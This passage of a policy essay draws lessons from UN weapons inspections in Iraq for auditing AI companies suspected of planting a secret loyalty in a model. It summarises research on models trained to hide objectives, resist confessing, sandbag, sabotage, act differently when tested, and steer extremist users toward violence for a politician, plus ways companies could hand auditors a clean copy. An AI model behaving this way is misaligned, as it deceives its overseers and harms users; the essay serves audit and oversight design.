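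Repeating a short run of 4,608 chip-hours would cost only about $9,200 at $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. If the company had removed the incriminating examples from the data it gave the auditor, the rerun should produce a different model. But an honest rerun can also produce a slightly different model, so the company would need to keep the exact settings. The auditor also can't repeat a run that the company never declared.

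### When the company owns its data centres

When a developer rents its chips, the provider keeps a copy of each monthly bill. If the developer owns its data centres, no outside operator has a record of who used which chips and when. The chip supplier still knows how many chips it delivered, and the power company knows how much electricity each site used. These records help an auditor check the developer's total computing use, but the breakdown of that total comes from the developer, the company under suspicion.

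UNSCOM could not use foreign suppliers' records to work out how many casings Iraq had made for chemical bombs, because Iraq had learned to make them itself with imported machinery. UNSCOM relied more on tracking chemical ingredients, most of which Iraq had to buy abroad. An auditor could likewise concentrate on what a company still gets from outsiders or leaves with them, such as labelled data and answers that customers have saved.

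The auditor could also install independent meters. Baker and colleagues suggest putting them on the equipment that supplies power to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. The auditor would learn much more from these meters than from one electricity bill for the whole site. If a server with eight chips drew full power for a week when the company had logged it as idle, the auditor would notice. But the company could call the work a routine experiment, and the auditor could not disprove that from the meter readings.

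Scher considers secret data centres that inspectors don't know about the hardest problem in policing a ban on AI research. A company would struggle to hide a large one from its builders, its power supplier and the tax authorities. But training a secret loyalty into a model might take only one or two servers in an ordinary office. An executive could buy them second-hand, and the chip maker's records might show only the original buyer. The executive would still have to copy the model's weights out of the company's systems and bring the altered version back. If the company guards its weights closely, the auditor may have a better chance of finding a record of those transfers than of the training itself.

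## Can an AI model be tested as inspectors tested samples?

A record of file transfers might show that an executive took away a model's weights and brought back a different version, but it would not show what had changed. To find out, auditors have to test the model itself, much as UN inspectors tested factory equipment and warhead fragments for traces of banned weapons. In Iraq, however, laboratory results often came late and were sometimes misleading.

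### What the samples missed

UNSCOM used suppliers' records, documents and interviews to expose the scale of Iraq's VX programme, and in 1996 Iraq declared that it had produced 3.9 tonnes. Laboratories first found VX breakdown products, the chemicals left when the agent decays, on factory equipment in 1997. According to *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work*, an appendix to UNMOVIC's history, the inspectors already knew by then that Iraq had made VX and at which plant, so the samples confirmed earlier evidence.

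Inspectors first checked the fragments of Iraq's special missile warheads in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998. One national laboratory then found VX breakdown products. Iraq, which denied ever putting VX into weapons, disputed the result. Later that year, three laboratories analysed other fragments. All three found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, not necessarily VX. The results suggested that someone had cleaned the warheads but did not establish what had been in them.

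The most misleading result came from Al Hakam, the factory where Iraq had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq cleaned the site before inspectors first visited in September 1991. They took several samples from the equipment, and the one laboratory that analysed them found no biological agents. Inspectors still thought the site odd because it had bunkers and air defences, and they returned in each of the next three years but found no proof. They also assumed that a germ weapons factory would have better safety barriers, as one would have in their own countries.

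Inspectors took no samples before 1995 at Al Dawrah, a genuine vaccine plant, because they thought it was legitimate. Iraq had also used the plant to make a biological agent.

Samples from Djerf al-Nadaf, the warehouse in Curveball's story, were also clean in 2003, and there was nothing to find. The inspectors could not have known from the samples alone that the clean result was correct at Djerf al-Nadaf but wrong at Al Hakam.

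### The inspectors' rules

UNMOVIC tightened its procedures because of these problems. At least two approved outside laboratories had to analyse each sample independently, and the inspectors kept a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled it. Iraq received one portion of each sample and UNMOVIC kept another, so both sides would have material to retest if Iraq disputed a result. The laboratories had to hand over their raw data, and UNMOVIC drew the conclusions itself.

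The appendix also recommends sampling early and routinely, rather than waiting for a specific suspicion. The inspectors might have done better at Al Hakam if they had also taken samples around the factory, including background samples for comparison. The appendix advises keeping samples until more sensitive methods exist, and warns that negative results can "easily lead to wrong conclusions" and help the inspected side.

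### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that developers often use to score answers during training, even when that made its answers worse for the user. Reward models can have biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend a film. The researchers trained their model on invented documents describing 52 such biases, then trained it to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so.

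The teams knew neither the objective nor how the researchers had trained the model. Three teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and didn't find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concludes that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. That's plausible, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, and the result of a single team is weak evidence.

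Anthropic later had an AI agent play the same game. It won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says that searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which examine the calculations inside a model, were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the results may overstate its ability.

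Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model and published its weights and training data. Asking the original model to write the user's next message had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of an AI assistant had done so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the new model after its makers trained it not to confess. A company could train a model the same way before handing it to auditors, much as Iraq cleaned Al Hakam.

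### How often do tests find a secret loyalty?

The most relevant experiment is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to serve a particular politician. If a user had extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% when the researchers substituted other politicians.

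They then tested the models with five questioning techniques, giving the auditors different amounts of information. They collected 30 answers from each model for each combination of technique and amount of information.

| What the auditor knew | Revealing answers from loyal models | Revealing answers from clean models |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden objective might exist | 0% | 0% |
| A secret loyalty might exist | 0% | 0% |
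| What would trigger the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| Whom the model might serve | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique | 0% |

The 17% is the share of answers, not audits, that revealed the loyalty (5 of 30). The clean models never gave such an answer, so even one would justify a closer look. If each answer had a 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 questions would produce at least one revealing answer more than 99% of the time. So a tip that names the beneficiary is more useful than the low percentages suggest.

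But the result depends on how the loyalty got into the model. For other models, the researchers mixed the loyalty examples into much larger amounts of ordinary data. No technique got more than one revealing answer in 30 from these models, even when the auditors knew the politician's name, and the model with the most diluted loyalty examples gave none.

Without the name of a suspected beneficiary, the auditor has to run many more tests. Suppose the model might be loyal to any of 50 people, and 100 kinds of situation might trigger the loyalty. Running 20 automated conversations for each combination would take 50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 conversations. If a tip identifies the chief executive, the number falls to 2,000, or 10,000 if the auditor repeats the tests with four other names as controls.

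Controls are necessary because a model that was never trained to be loyal can still appear loyal. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI auditing agent that holds long conversations with a model. When they gave Petri the politician's name and the trigger, it drew out loyal behaviour from the three main trained models in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest model appeared loyal in 14 of 20 audits before any loyalty training, and in only 8 of 20 afterwards. An auditor who tested only the version without loyalty training could easily have accused an innocent company.

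Other names can serve as controls too. In a separate test of the middle-sized model with the same five questioning techniques, the rate was 18% for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. The rates for the other politicians served much the same purpose as background samples from around a factory, which showed how much of a suspicious substance was there anyway.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of secrets in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. With the best tool, which had another AI write varied texts for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was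 22.2%. The scoring was lenient, since the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the rates don't show how often the investigator would have reported one in a model that had none.

These figures give a rough idea of how much a clean test should reassure an auditor. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would find a loyalty 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5%. If it would find one only 22% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%, so the auditor has learned very little.

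The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's best models would probably do better. But a company could also use them to hide a loyalty more carefully.

Looking inside the weights may help, though the evidence on loyalties is thin. *LoyalLens*, a small 2026 project by 2vane, reports perfectly separating a loyal model from a clean one by comparing their internal calculations. The two models' training was nearly identical, differing in only about 120 pieces of text in the answers. An auditor would rarely have such a similar clean model for comparison, and the method had to be given one named beneficiary at a time.

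### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. An AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data taught the loyalty, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from that part. When the share was only about 3%, 1 of the 3 conversations with the highest rating came from it. The monitor raised some false alarms, but a person could check three conversations in a few minutes.

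Their planted conversations encouraged political violence, which a monitor ought to notice. Examples that only described the chief executive a little too warmly would be harder to spot. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that innocuous-looking data can also pass on behavioural traits, so reading the data is not enough. The company might also remove the planted examples before supplying the dataset. Still, training data has been useful in both experiments, just as inspectors learned where to look for VX from suppliers' records and documents.

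### False alarms and human judgement

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on some tests. They classified only one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were underperforming deliberately and wrongly flagged the other three, whose makers had given them harmless odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. When the auditors could also train the models, they classified two of five correctly, still fewer than the two and a half they would have averaged by tossing a coin for each model.

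Auditors have done better against models that were not trained to hide. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a human working with an AI agent had caught all three models that the company had built as saboteurs and wrongly flagged neither of two harmless ones. The agent alone found only one saboteur. The human caught the others by reading the conversations that the agent had scored as most concerning. The result is encouraging for ordinary safety checks, but an executive's model would probably be trained to hide.

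### Is it the model that customers use?

UN inspectors took their own samples from the equipment. An auditor will usually have to accept a copy of the model from the company, which could supply a clean version while customers use one with a hidden loyalty. A cryptographic fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the copy since the auditor received it, but not that the copy matches the model customers use.

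The auditor could ask the copy and the public service the same questions, using accounts that the company can't connect with the audit. A model's answers often vary, so the auditor would need to ask each question many times. The company may also add hidden instructions to customers' conversations, and the auditor would need those instructions to make a fair comparison.

Different answers would be a good reason to investigate, but matching answers would not rule out a swap. In everyday conversation, Lamerton and Roger's loyal models were statistically almost indistinguishable from the originals. The auditor would see a difference only by asking about something close to the trigger. The model might also recognise the test and behave well, a problem the research agenda raises too.

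### Keeping copies for better tests

The inspectors' advice to store samples suits AI models particularly well. Unlike a chemical sample, a copy of the weights doesn't decay or get used up by analysis, so auditors can test it as often as they like.

The model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues published shows how useful this can be. Their simple questioning techniques failed on it in 2025. A new method in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) then pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases without anyone specifying what to look for.

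Before a model writes each piece of text, it gives every possible next piece a score. Diff Mining runs a model and an earlier version of it on the same ordinary web pages, lists the words whose scores have risen most, and counts how often each word is listed. A model trained on false facts about baking might raise its score for "cake" even on a page about something else. A name that kept appearing would give the auditor a lead, though an innocent company might also have trained its model to know more about its own chief executive.

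This method needs the earlier version as well as the finished one. The auditor should therefore keep the model from before post-training, every version that the company releases, and the software needed to run them. A 2-terabyte model would cost about $480 a year to store at $20 per terabyte per month, and guarding it against theft would cost more.

Companies should deposit a copy of each model version on the day they release it, because deposits, like training logs, have to start before anyone suspects a problem. A deposited copy can also help an innocent company, because auditors could use it to check an accusation made years later without relying on the company's word.

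### Which nuclear inspection tools have a software version?

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. Many of these tools depend on measuring nuclear material, which has no close equivalent in software. Krawec discusses three that do not need a radiation detector. A public database of news, company announcements and research papers about AI seems the easiest to create, because nobody would need the companies' permission. Voluntary reports on matters such as computing use come next. A complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets the lowest rating, because it would require an authority with the power to demand it.

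None of the three involves examining a model. But most of the inspectors' rules for handling samples have a fairly close software version:

| What inspectors did or recommended | Equivalent for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record who handled each sample | Fingerprint the weights and log access to them | The company may have supplied the wrong weights |
| Split the sample with Iraq | Give each side an identical copy | Thieves have another copy to steal |
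| Use two laboratories | Use two audit teams that work separately | Both may rely on tests that miss the loyalty |
| Take background samples | Test clean models and other people's names | A truly clean version may not exist |
| Store samples for years | Deposit every released version | Deposits must begin before the misconduct |

The IAEA also compares what a country reports with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish. Krawec recommends the same for AI. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty could compare the company's training log with tests on the deposited copies and with customers' saved answers. A change that shows up in the copies and the answers but not in the log would give the auditor something specific to ask about, even if no single test has revealed whom the model serves.

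## Why did inspectors go on suspecting weapons that no longer existed?

By early 1992, Iraq had got rid of almost all the chemical and biological weapons and missiles it was hiding, but UN inspectors were still searching for them in March 2003. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in a company's logs, models and interviews also has to decide when to stop looking.

### The secret destruction of 1991

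In July 1991 Iraq was hiding dozens of missiles, thousands of chemical munitions and a whole biological weapons programme, and inspectors had just photographed its nuclear equipment on trucks at Fallujah. Inspectors might find the remaining weapons if Iraq kept them, but handing them over would mean admitting that its April declarations were false, so Iraq's leaders decided to destroy them in secret. Crews burned or blew up weapons and emptied chemicals into the ground, with no inspectors there to count what was destroyed.

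A 2004 CIA review, quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, concluded that Iraq was trying to make its false declarations true after the event. Once the weapons were gone, Iraq could say it had none and be correct "in a legalistic sense". In an Oxford lecture, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) said that several Iraqi officials had independently given a different reason: they feared an attack if they admitted to weapons that other countries didn't know about.

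Iraq disclosed the destruction in March 1992 and gave a fuller account in May. According to the United Nations report of October 1995, Iraq had deliberately falsified both accounts. It claimed to have destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83. It also gave false numbers for imported missile parts, and it falsified the warhead count to hide its work on new types.

UNSCOM eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds that Iraq had bought. But Iraq could also build engines, so it might have built other missiles that were not on any list, and in 1995 it could not prove how many engines it had made.

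After his capture, Saddam Hussein admitted that destroying weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake. When his American questioner asked whether Iraq had also been wrong not to disclose everything, Saddam called it a very good question but did not answer it.

### Why the ledger never closed

In a material balance, an error in any number can look like hidden weapons. For example, Iraq said it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document listed only about 13,000. Hans Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that the missing 6,500 bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The gap might have been due to a hidden arsenal or to poor wartime record-keeping. Nobody found such an arsenal after the invasion, but Iraq could not show beforehand which explanation was right.

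Iraq also held back papers that would have helped its case. The CIA learned after 2003 that Iraq had hidden its records of using and destroying Scud propellant, which were evidence of how much it had left. Iraq hid them because they would also have revealed that it had made its own oxidiser, the liquid that lets the fuel burn, before 1991.

The security services had carried out much of the destruction, and Iraq did not want to implicate them. Even when its totals were right, it could not give a convincing account of how the weapons had disappeared.

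Correcting one account could also undermine another. In the spring of 1995 Tariq Aziz wanted to settle the matter of the biological programme by admitting to it. According to Braut-Hegghammer, Hussein Kamel objected that Iraq had hidden its biological weapons among its chemical ones, so admitting to them would reopen every file. They compromised, and on 1 July Iraq said that it had made the biological agents but never put them into weapons. This protected the chemical figures, but it was hard to believe that a country would make so much agent for no purpose.

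The CIA review found that Iraq ended its major concealment operations in 1995, after Kamel defected, and ordered officials to release information without restrictions. That November, Aziz told Saddam that Iraq's production of 200 bombs was now proven, "and we must prove that they have been destroyed," but Iraq had also destroyed much of the evidence it needed to do so.

Iraq's declarations were now largely accurate, but without supporting evidence they looked much like its earlier lies. UNMOVIC says that after Kamel's defection the inspectors increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had nothing left.

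### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group presented its final report in Washington on 6 October 2004, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Report Concludes Iraq Had No WMD When Invaded* (2004). The group had advantages that the UN inspectors never had, because the invading powers held many of Iraq's former leaders in prison and had captured much of the government's paperwork. But the prisoners feared prosecution, and many blamed people who were dead or had fled.

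The report's key findings, starting with those of its first part, *Regime Strategic Intent*, mostly confirmed what Iraq had been saying. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and its ability to restart the programme had steadily declined. It had also destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and there was no credible sign that it had made more. The searchers found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions, but no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scuds.

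Even the Survey Group could not fully account for Iraq's biological weapons. Iraq had by then declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents. The Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132, which left up to 25 unexplained. It also had no clear account of what had happened to the agent Iraq had stored in bulk.

The Iraqis responsible for the anthrax gave the UN a false account up to the war and told the truth only several months after it. The full report explains that they had dumped anthrax within sight of one of Saddam's palaces and were too frightened to tell the regime. The UN inspectors were therefore right that Iraq's account was false, but these Iraqis had lied out of fear, not to hide a remaining arsenal.

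The inspectors had better reasons for suspicion in the early years. According to Braut-Hegghammer, they privately told Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. But from 1992 to 1994 Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, its secret germ weapons factory. The Survey Group judged that Iraq meant to return to making biological weapons when it could, and that it gave up this plan only in late 1995. Saddam still hoped to rebuild some weapons after sanctions ended, though the Survey Group found no written plan to do so.

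### Did inspections stop Iraq from rebuilding?

The Survey Group's findings lend some support to UNMOVIC's claim that inspections deterred Iraq. The group found that aggressive inspections had forced Saddam to admit to the nuclear programme and give up parts of it. Until 1998, UN monitoring also made it risky to use civilian laboratories for secret weapons work.

The four years without inspectors, from the end of 1998 to late 2002, are a rough test of how much their presence mattered. Iraq sped up its missile work, building the Al Samud II, which exceeded the 150-kilometre limit by about 30 kilometres, and drawing up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. But it did not restart its chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. Braut-Hegghammer found records from this period of scientists proposing new weapons programmes and officials rejecting them because they would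 violate UN resolutions.

Something besides the inspectors' presence was probably holding Iraq back, because it restarted only its missile work once they had left. The Survey Group attributes Iraq's restraint on chemical weapons to its hope of ending sanctions and its fear of attack if such weapons were discovered. Part of that fear was that inspectors might return.

Iraq was also allowed to build short-range missiles, so it already had the factories, the engineers and an excuse for work on banned longer-range ones. At an AI company, ordinary post-training would provide similar cover, and an auditor's continuing presence would probably be most useful there.

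### Why did Iraq behave as if it were guilty?

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting inspections mainly to preserve its future options, rather than for fear of revealing past misdeeds. This was a sensible view at the time, and the expansion of Al Hakam suggests it stayed partly right for several years. Braut-Hegghammer criticizes governments for never seriously reconsidering it as Iraq's behaviour changed.

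After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had destroyed the weapons but wanted Iran to believe he still had some. *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* (Helfont, 2023) traces this idea partly to George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam and learned that he feared an Iranian invasion. An Iraqi general also spoke of "deterrence by doubt". According to PBS (2004), Charles Duelfer, who led the Survey Group, said Saddam wanted the world to think Iraq had more weapons capability than it did.

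The evidence for a bluff is weak. Iraq spent a decade telling the world that it had no such weapons, which would have undermined a bluff meant to frighten Iran. Helfont reports that scholars have found no sign of the strategy in millions of pages of Iraqi records, and that the general later backed away from the phrase. In a private meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Some senior Iraqis still thought hidden weapons might exist, but they had no direct knowledge of any. Fear of Iran better explains why Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons one day.

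Fear for the regime's safety explains some of the obstruction much better. To prove that the hiding had stopped, Iraq would have had to open the Special Security Organization to inspectors, and that organization also protected Saddam from coups. The inspectors might then have passed its files and methods to the United States, which wanted to overthrow him. This fits Iraq's efforts to keep inspectors out of palaces and barracks after 1995. It does less to explain why Iraq gave false figures for VX and missile engines.

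Those lies fit what Braut-Hegghammer calls the "cheater's dilemma". Both admission and denial seemed to prolong the sanctions, so Iraq's leaders argued about how much to reveal and often settled on half-truths.

Ministers also spent hours pleading with reluctant staff to cooperate with the inspectors. Some officials hid documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. So leaders who spoke honestly could still be wrong about what their officials had hidden.

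*Sanctions with Inspectors* builds on this account but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Iraq needed a reason to think that honesty would end the sanctions, but in March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. This helps explain why Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998 but, as the chapter acknowledges, not why it let inspectors back in 2002, when it had little hope of a reward.

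Several of these explanations can be right, each for different years. Iraq's leaders hid weapons in 1991 because they hoped to keep them and feared punishment. The cheater's dilemma best explains the half-truths that followed. After 1995, the regime's fear for its security and its growing belief that sanctions would never end became more important.

By 2002 even Iraq's precautions made it look guilty. Its officials left some previously declared facts out of the new declaration, fearing that someone would read them as a violation. They also told staff never to mention nerve gas, and the inspectors took such measures as attempts to hide evidence. American intelligence intercepted an order to clean a site before inspectors arrived, and Colin Powell presented the order to the Security Council as evidence of a cover-up. Iraqi records later showed that officials were worried about residue from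 a programme that had ended long before.

Early that year Iraq had considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation treaties and reveal military details about missiles. Braut-Hegghammer points out that none of them said it would reveal a current programme.

The CIA later recognised its own part in the mistake. In a review excerpted by Time, it wrote that once analysts know a party is good at deceiving, that knowledge heavily influences everything they conclude about it.

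### How much does evasion prove?

Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that a country is or isn't hiding weapons. A guilty country has a 90% chance of being evasive, and an innocent one has a 60% chance, because it has other secrets to protect. Out of 100 guilty countries and 100 innocent ones, 90 guilty and 60 innocent countries would be evasive:

90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 60%

So evasive conduct should raise the inspector's suspicion only from 50% to 60%.

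Repeated evasion should make the inspector much more confident of guilt only if the acts are independent. In that case, each act multiplies the odds of guilt by 90/60, or 1.5, and five of them would raise the probability to about 88%. But the acts may all have the same cause. If an innocent country is evasive because it fears a coup, it will probably be evasive on every visit, and the fifth refusal adds almost nothing to the first. In Iraq, many separate incidents came from a few lasting fears, so they were weaker evidence than the same number of independent incidents would have been.

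With the same figures, open cooperation is more informative than evasion. Ten of the guilty countries and 40 of the innocent ones would cooperate, so a cooperative country would be innocent 80% of the time. A guilty country that understood this would try to appear cooperative, so the inspector should give weight only to cooperation that is hard to fake, such as handing over original records before anyone asks.

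### Companies with something else to hide

An innocent AI company would have many reasons to obstruct an auditor. Its training methods may be worth billions to a competitor. Its lawyers may refuse to give the auditor the advice they gave executives, which the law usually lets a client keep confidential. The company may also be hiding something embarrassing but unrelated to a secret loyalty, such as training on books it had no right to use.

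If the auditor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the company's leaders have planted a loyalty, and the figures of 90% and 60% apply, a refusal raises that chance only to about 7%, which would be a poor basis for an accusation.

Auditors can learn more by offering a solution to each objection an innocent organization might have. They could read the code in a guarded room and leave their own devices outside. An independent lawyer could separate confidential legal advice from other documents. The auditors could also agree not to report unrelated matters, except serious crimes or dangers.

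Suppose that after such an offer, 60% of guilty companies would still refuse, but only 10% of innocent ones. A second refusal would then raise the probability of guilt from about 7% to about 32%. That is a good reason to look much harder, though the company would still probably be innocent.

### A duty to keep records

A company can't prove that its model has no secret loyalty, but it can prove that it kept its training logs and a copy of every model it released. The law could require companies to keep these records, so that missing records would themselves be an offence, as E.ON's broken seal was.

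Such a duty matters most when a company discovers a problem itself. Suppose a security team finds that a former executive planted a loyalty in the company's model. The company could retrain the model, delete the old version and tell nobody. Customers would be safer, but the company would have repeated Iraq's mistake of 1991. If the story came out later, the company could not show whom the model had served, for how long, or that the loyalty was gone. It should instead stop using the model, keep a sealed copy and call the auditor before fixing anything.

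Destroying records can justify a conclusion against the company, but that conclusion should be narrow. If someone deletes the data from one training run after a preservation order, the auditor could treat every model from that run as untrustworthy. Governments could stop using those models until the company retrained them from an earlier version. This would protect the public and remove much of the benefit of deleting the evidence, without assuming that the chief executive was guilty.

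A company also needs a reason to admit to a past lie. In August 1995 Iraq handed over the Haidar Farm documents, which the CIA later judged a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. But the documents mainly strengthened Iraq's reputation as a skilled deceiver, because they revealed earlier lies that the inspectors could hardly ignore. Iraq's leaders learned from this that honesty brought them more trouble.

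An auditor could deal with this by separating penalties from scrutiny. A company that confesses late would get a smaller fine, but the auditor would still recheck every statement that the confession contradicted. The largest reductions should go to companies that reveal something the auditor did not know. Iraq had the opposite incentive, so it mostly admitted what inspectors could already prove. The reductions should also shrink over time, or executives would wait to see whether the auditor was close to finding out.

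### When should an auditor close a case?

South Africa's example shows that inspectors can close a case without perfect records. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built a few nuclear weapons and had already dismantled them. Like Iraq, South Africa had disarmed without inspectors present. But its officials briefed the IAEA in detail, and inspectors could study the enrichment plant's daily logs and surviving fragments of weapon parts.

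Even so, the IAEA could not make the uranium figures balance at first, partly because an unexpectedly large amount of uranium had stayed inside the enrichment machinery. Forden (2018) says in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* that fully verifying the balance took 18 years. Before then, the IAEA had concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with the programme South Africa had described.

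Forden recommends aiming for a "technically coherent picture", an account of a programme in which the documents, equipment and physical evidence fit together. Inspectors then look for anything that contradicts it, and if they find nothing significant, governments can decide to accept it. The IAEA formed such a picture of Iraq's nuclear programme, and the Survey Group's findings later supported it.

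This standard suits nuclear weapons because the uranium missing from a small gap in the figures may not be enough for a bomb. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, since someone can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. A secret loyalty in a model is more like a biological weapon, because a few thousand training examples might be enough to create one. An auditor would therefore need to test the models as well as check that the company's account is coherent.

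Someone also has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

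Daley expects similar disputes over an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Each side would limit inspections for fear of spying, which would leave doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement would use these doubts to demand more intrusive inspections, which would increase the fear of spying. Daley proposes stating the remaining uncertainty openly and requiring evidence for each new demand, so that opponents can't keep raising the standard for compliance.

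The problem should be easier to manage with a company, because its auditor is not a rival state and a court can punish an auditor who leaks trade secrets. But the point about the finish line applies directly to companies. Resolution 687 did not say exactly how much Iraq had to prove, and lifting the sanctions still required a Security Council decision. Daley's rule might not have helped Iraq much, though, because UNSCOM often had good evidence for its new demands, such as the missile-guidance equipment it caught Iraq buying in 1995.

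A regulator could publish conditions like these before an audit begins:

- The company has produced every record it had a duty to keep, or has given a convincing explanation for each gap.
- Every model it released matches the result of a logged training run.
- Two separate teams have tested those models for loyalty to an agreed list of people and found none.
- The logs, tests, outside records and interviews contain no unexplained contradiction that could conceal a loyalty.

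The company should know these conditions, but not which runs the auditor will examine or which questions the testers will ask. Otherwise, an executive could use a published allowance for gaps to work out how much the company could hide.

The regulator would also have to say how much risk it accepts. Suppose one clean test has already reduced the chance of a loyalty from 10% to about 4.5%. If a second, independent test would find half of the loyalties that the first misses, another clean result reduces the chance to about 2.3%. The real figure might be higher, because the second test may also miss a loyalty that someone has hidden from the first. A regulator might accept this risk in a model that recommends films but not in one that helps to command an army.

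The regulator should be able to reopen a closed case. A credible new witness, a contradictory document or a better test would each be a good reason to do so, but a general feeling that the company is still hiding something would not.

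## Who stood behind the inspectors, and who would stand behind a company's auditors?

A regulator's conditions for closing a case are of little use if the company won't let the auditors in. UNSCOM had wide rights of entry but no police or troops. When Iraqi guards shut a gate, the inspectors could only complain to the Security Council and wait. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Saddam's Iraq* (2000), Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's former deputy chairman, said that UNSCOM had no power except what the Council gave it, and that the work was lonely when "everybody is looking in the opposite direction".

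### What kept the doors open in Iraq

Sanctions were the main pressure on Iraq at first. The UN Security Council barred every country from importing Iraqi oil, which cut the government off from most of its income. Hans Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that people had expected the sanctions to make Iraq declare everything and disarm quickly. When Iraq resisted, it took threats of force to get inspectors into particular buildings, as in the standoffs of 1991 and 1992.

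Both kinds of pressure worked best when the Council's members agreed, but by the late 1990s they were divided. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring.

All five permanent members of the Security Council could veto its decisions, so it couldn't lift sanctions without American consent or authorise force without Russian consent. Iraq therefore had little hope of a reward for cooperating and less reason to fear the Council if it refused.

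Duelfer thought a single determined country has an advantage over a coalition, because the coalition's members gradually develop other priorities. Some Council members worried about the harm sanctions did to Iraqi civilians. Others saw a double standard after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Such a coalition can weaken quickly. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of the five permanent members has a 5% chance each year of withdrawing its support, independently of the others. The chance that all five still support the inspectors is 0.95^5, or 77%, after one year and 0.95^35, or 17%, after seven.

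### Special rules for sensitive sites

In June 1996 Rolf Ekeus and Tariq Aziz agreed on special rules for sites that Iraq called sensitive. Inspectors would accept some delay before going in, but while they waited they could watch the entrances and exits and fly helicopters overhead. In evidence quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Ekeus said that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed the agreement. The US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities?* suggests that Ekeus saw no other way to make Iraq comply.

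The rules were a sensible compromise for someone who couldn't force their way in. But inspectors watching the exits couldn't stop papers from being destroyed inside, as the burning incinerator at the Irrigation Ministry had shown three months earlier. Iraq could also demand special treatment for more places.

By early 1998 Iraq had closed eight "presidential sites" to inspectors, and the United States was preparing to attack. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a deal with Aziz on 23 February, as Diamond and Leklem reported in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites*. Inspectors could enter the sites if senior diplomats came too. Twenty diplomats took part in the first visits, which began on 26 March, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (1998).

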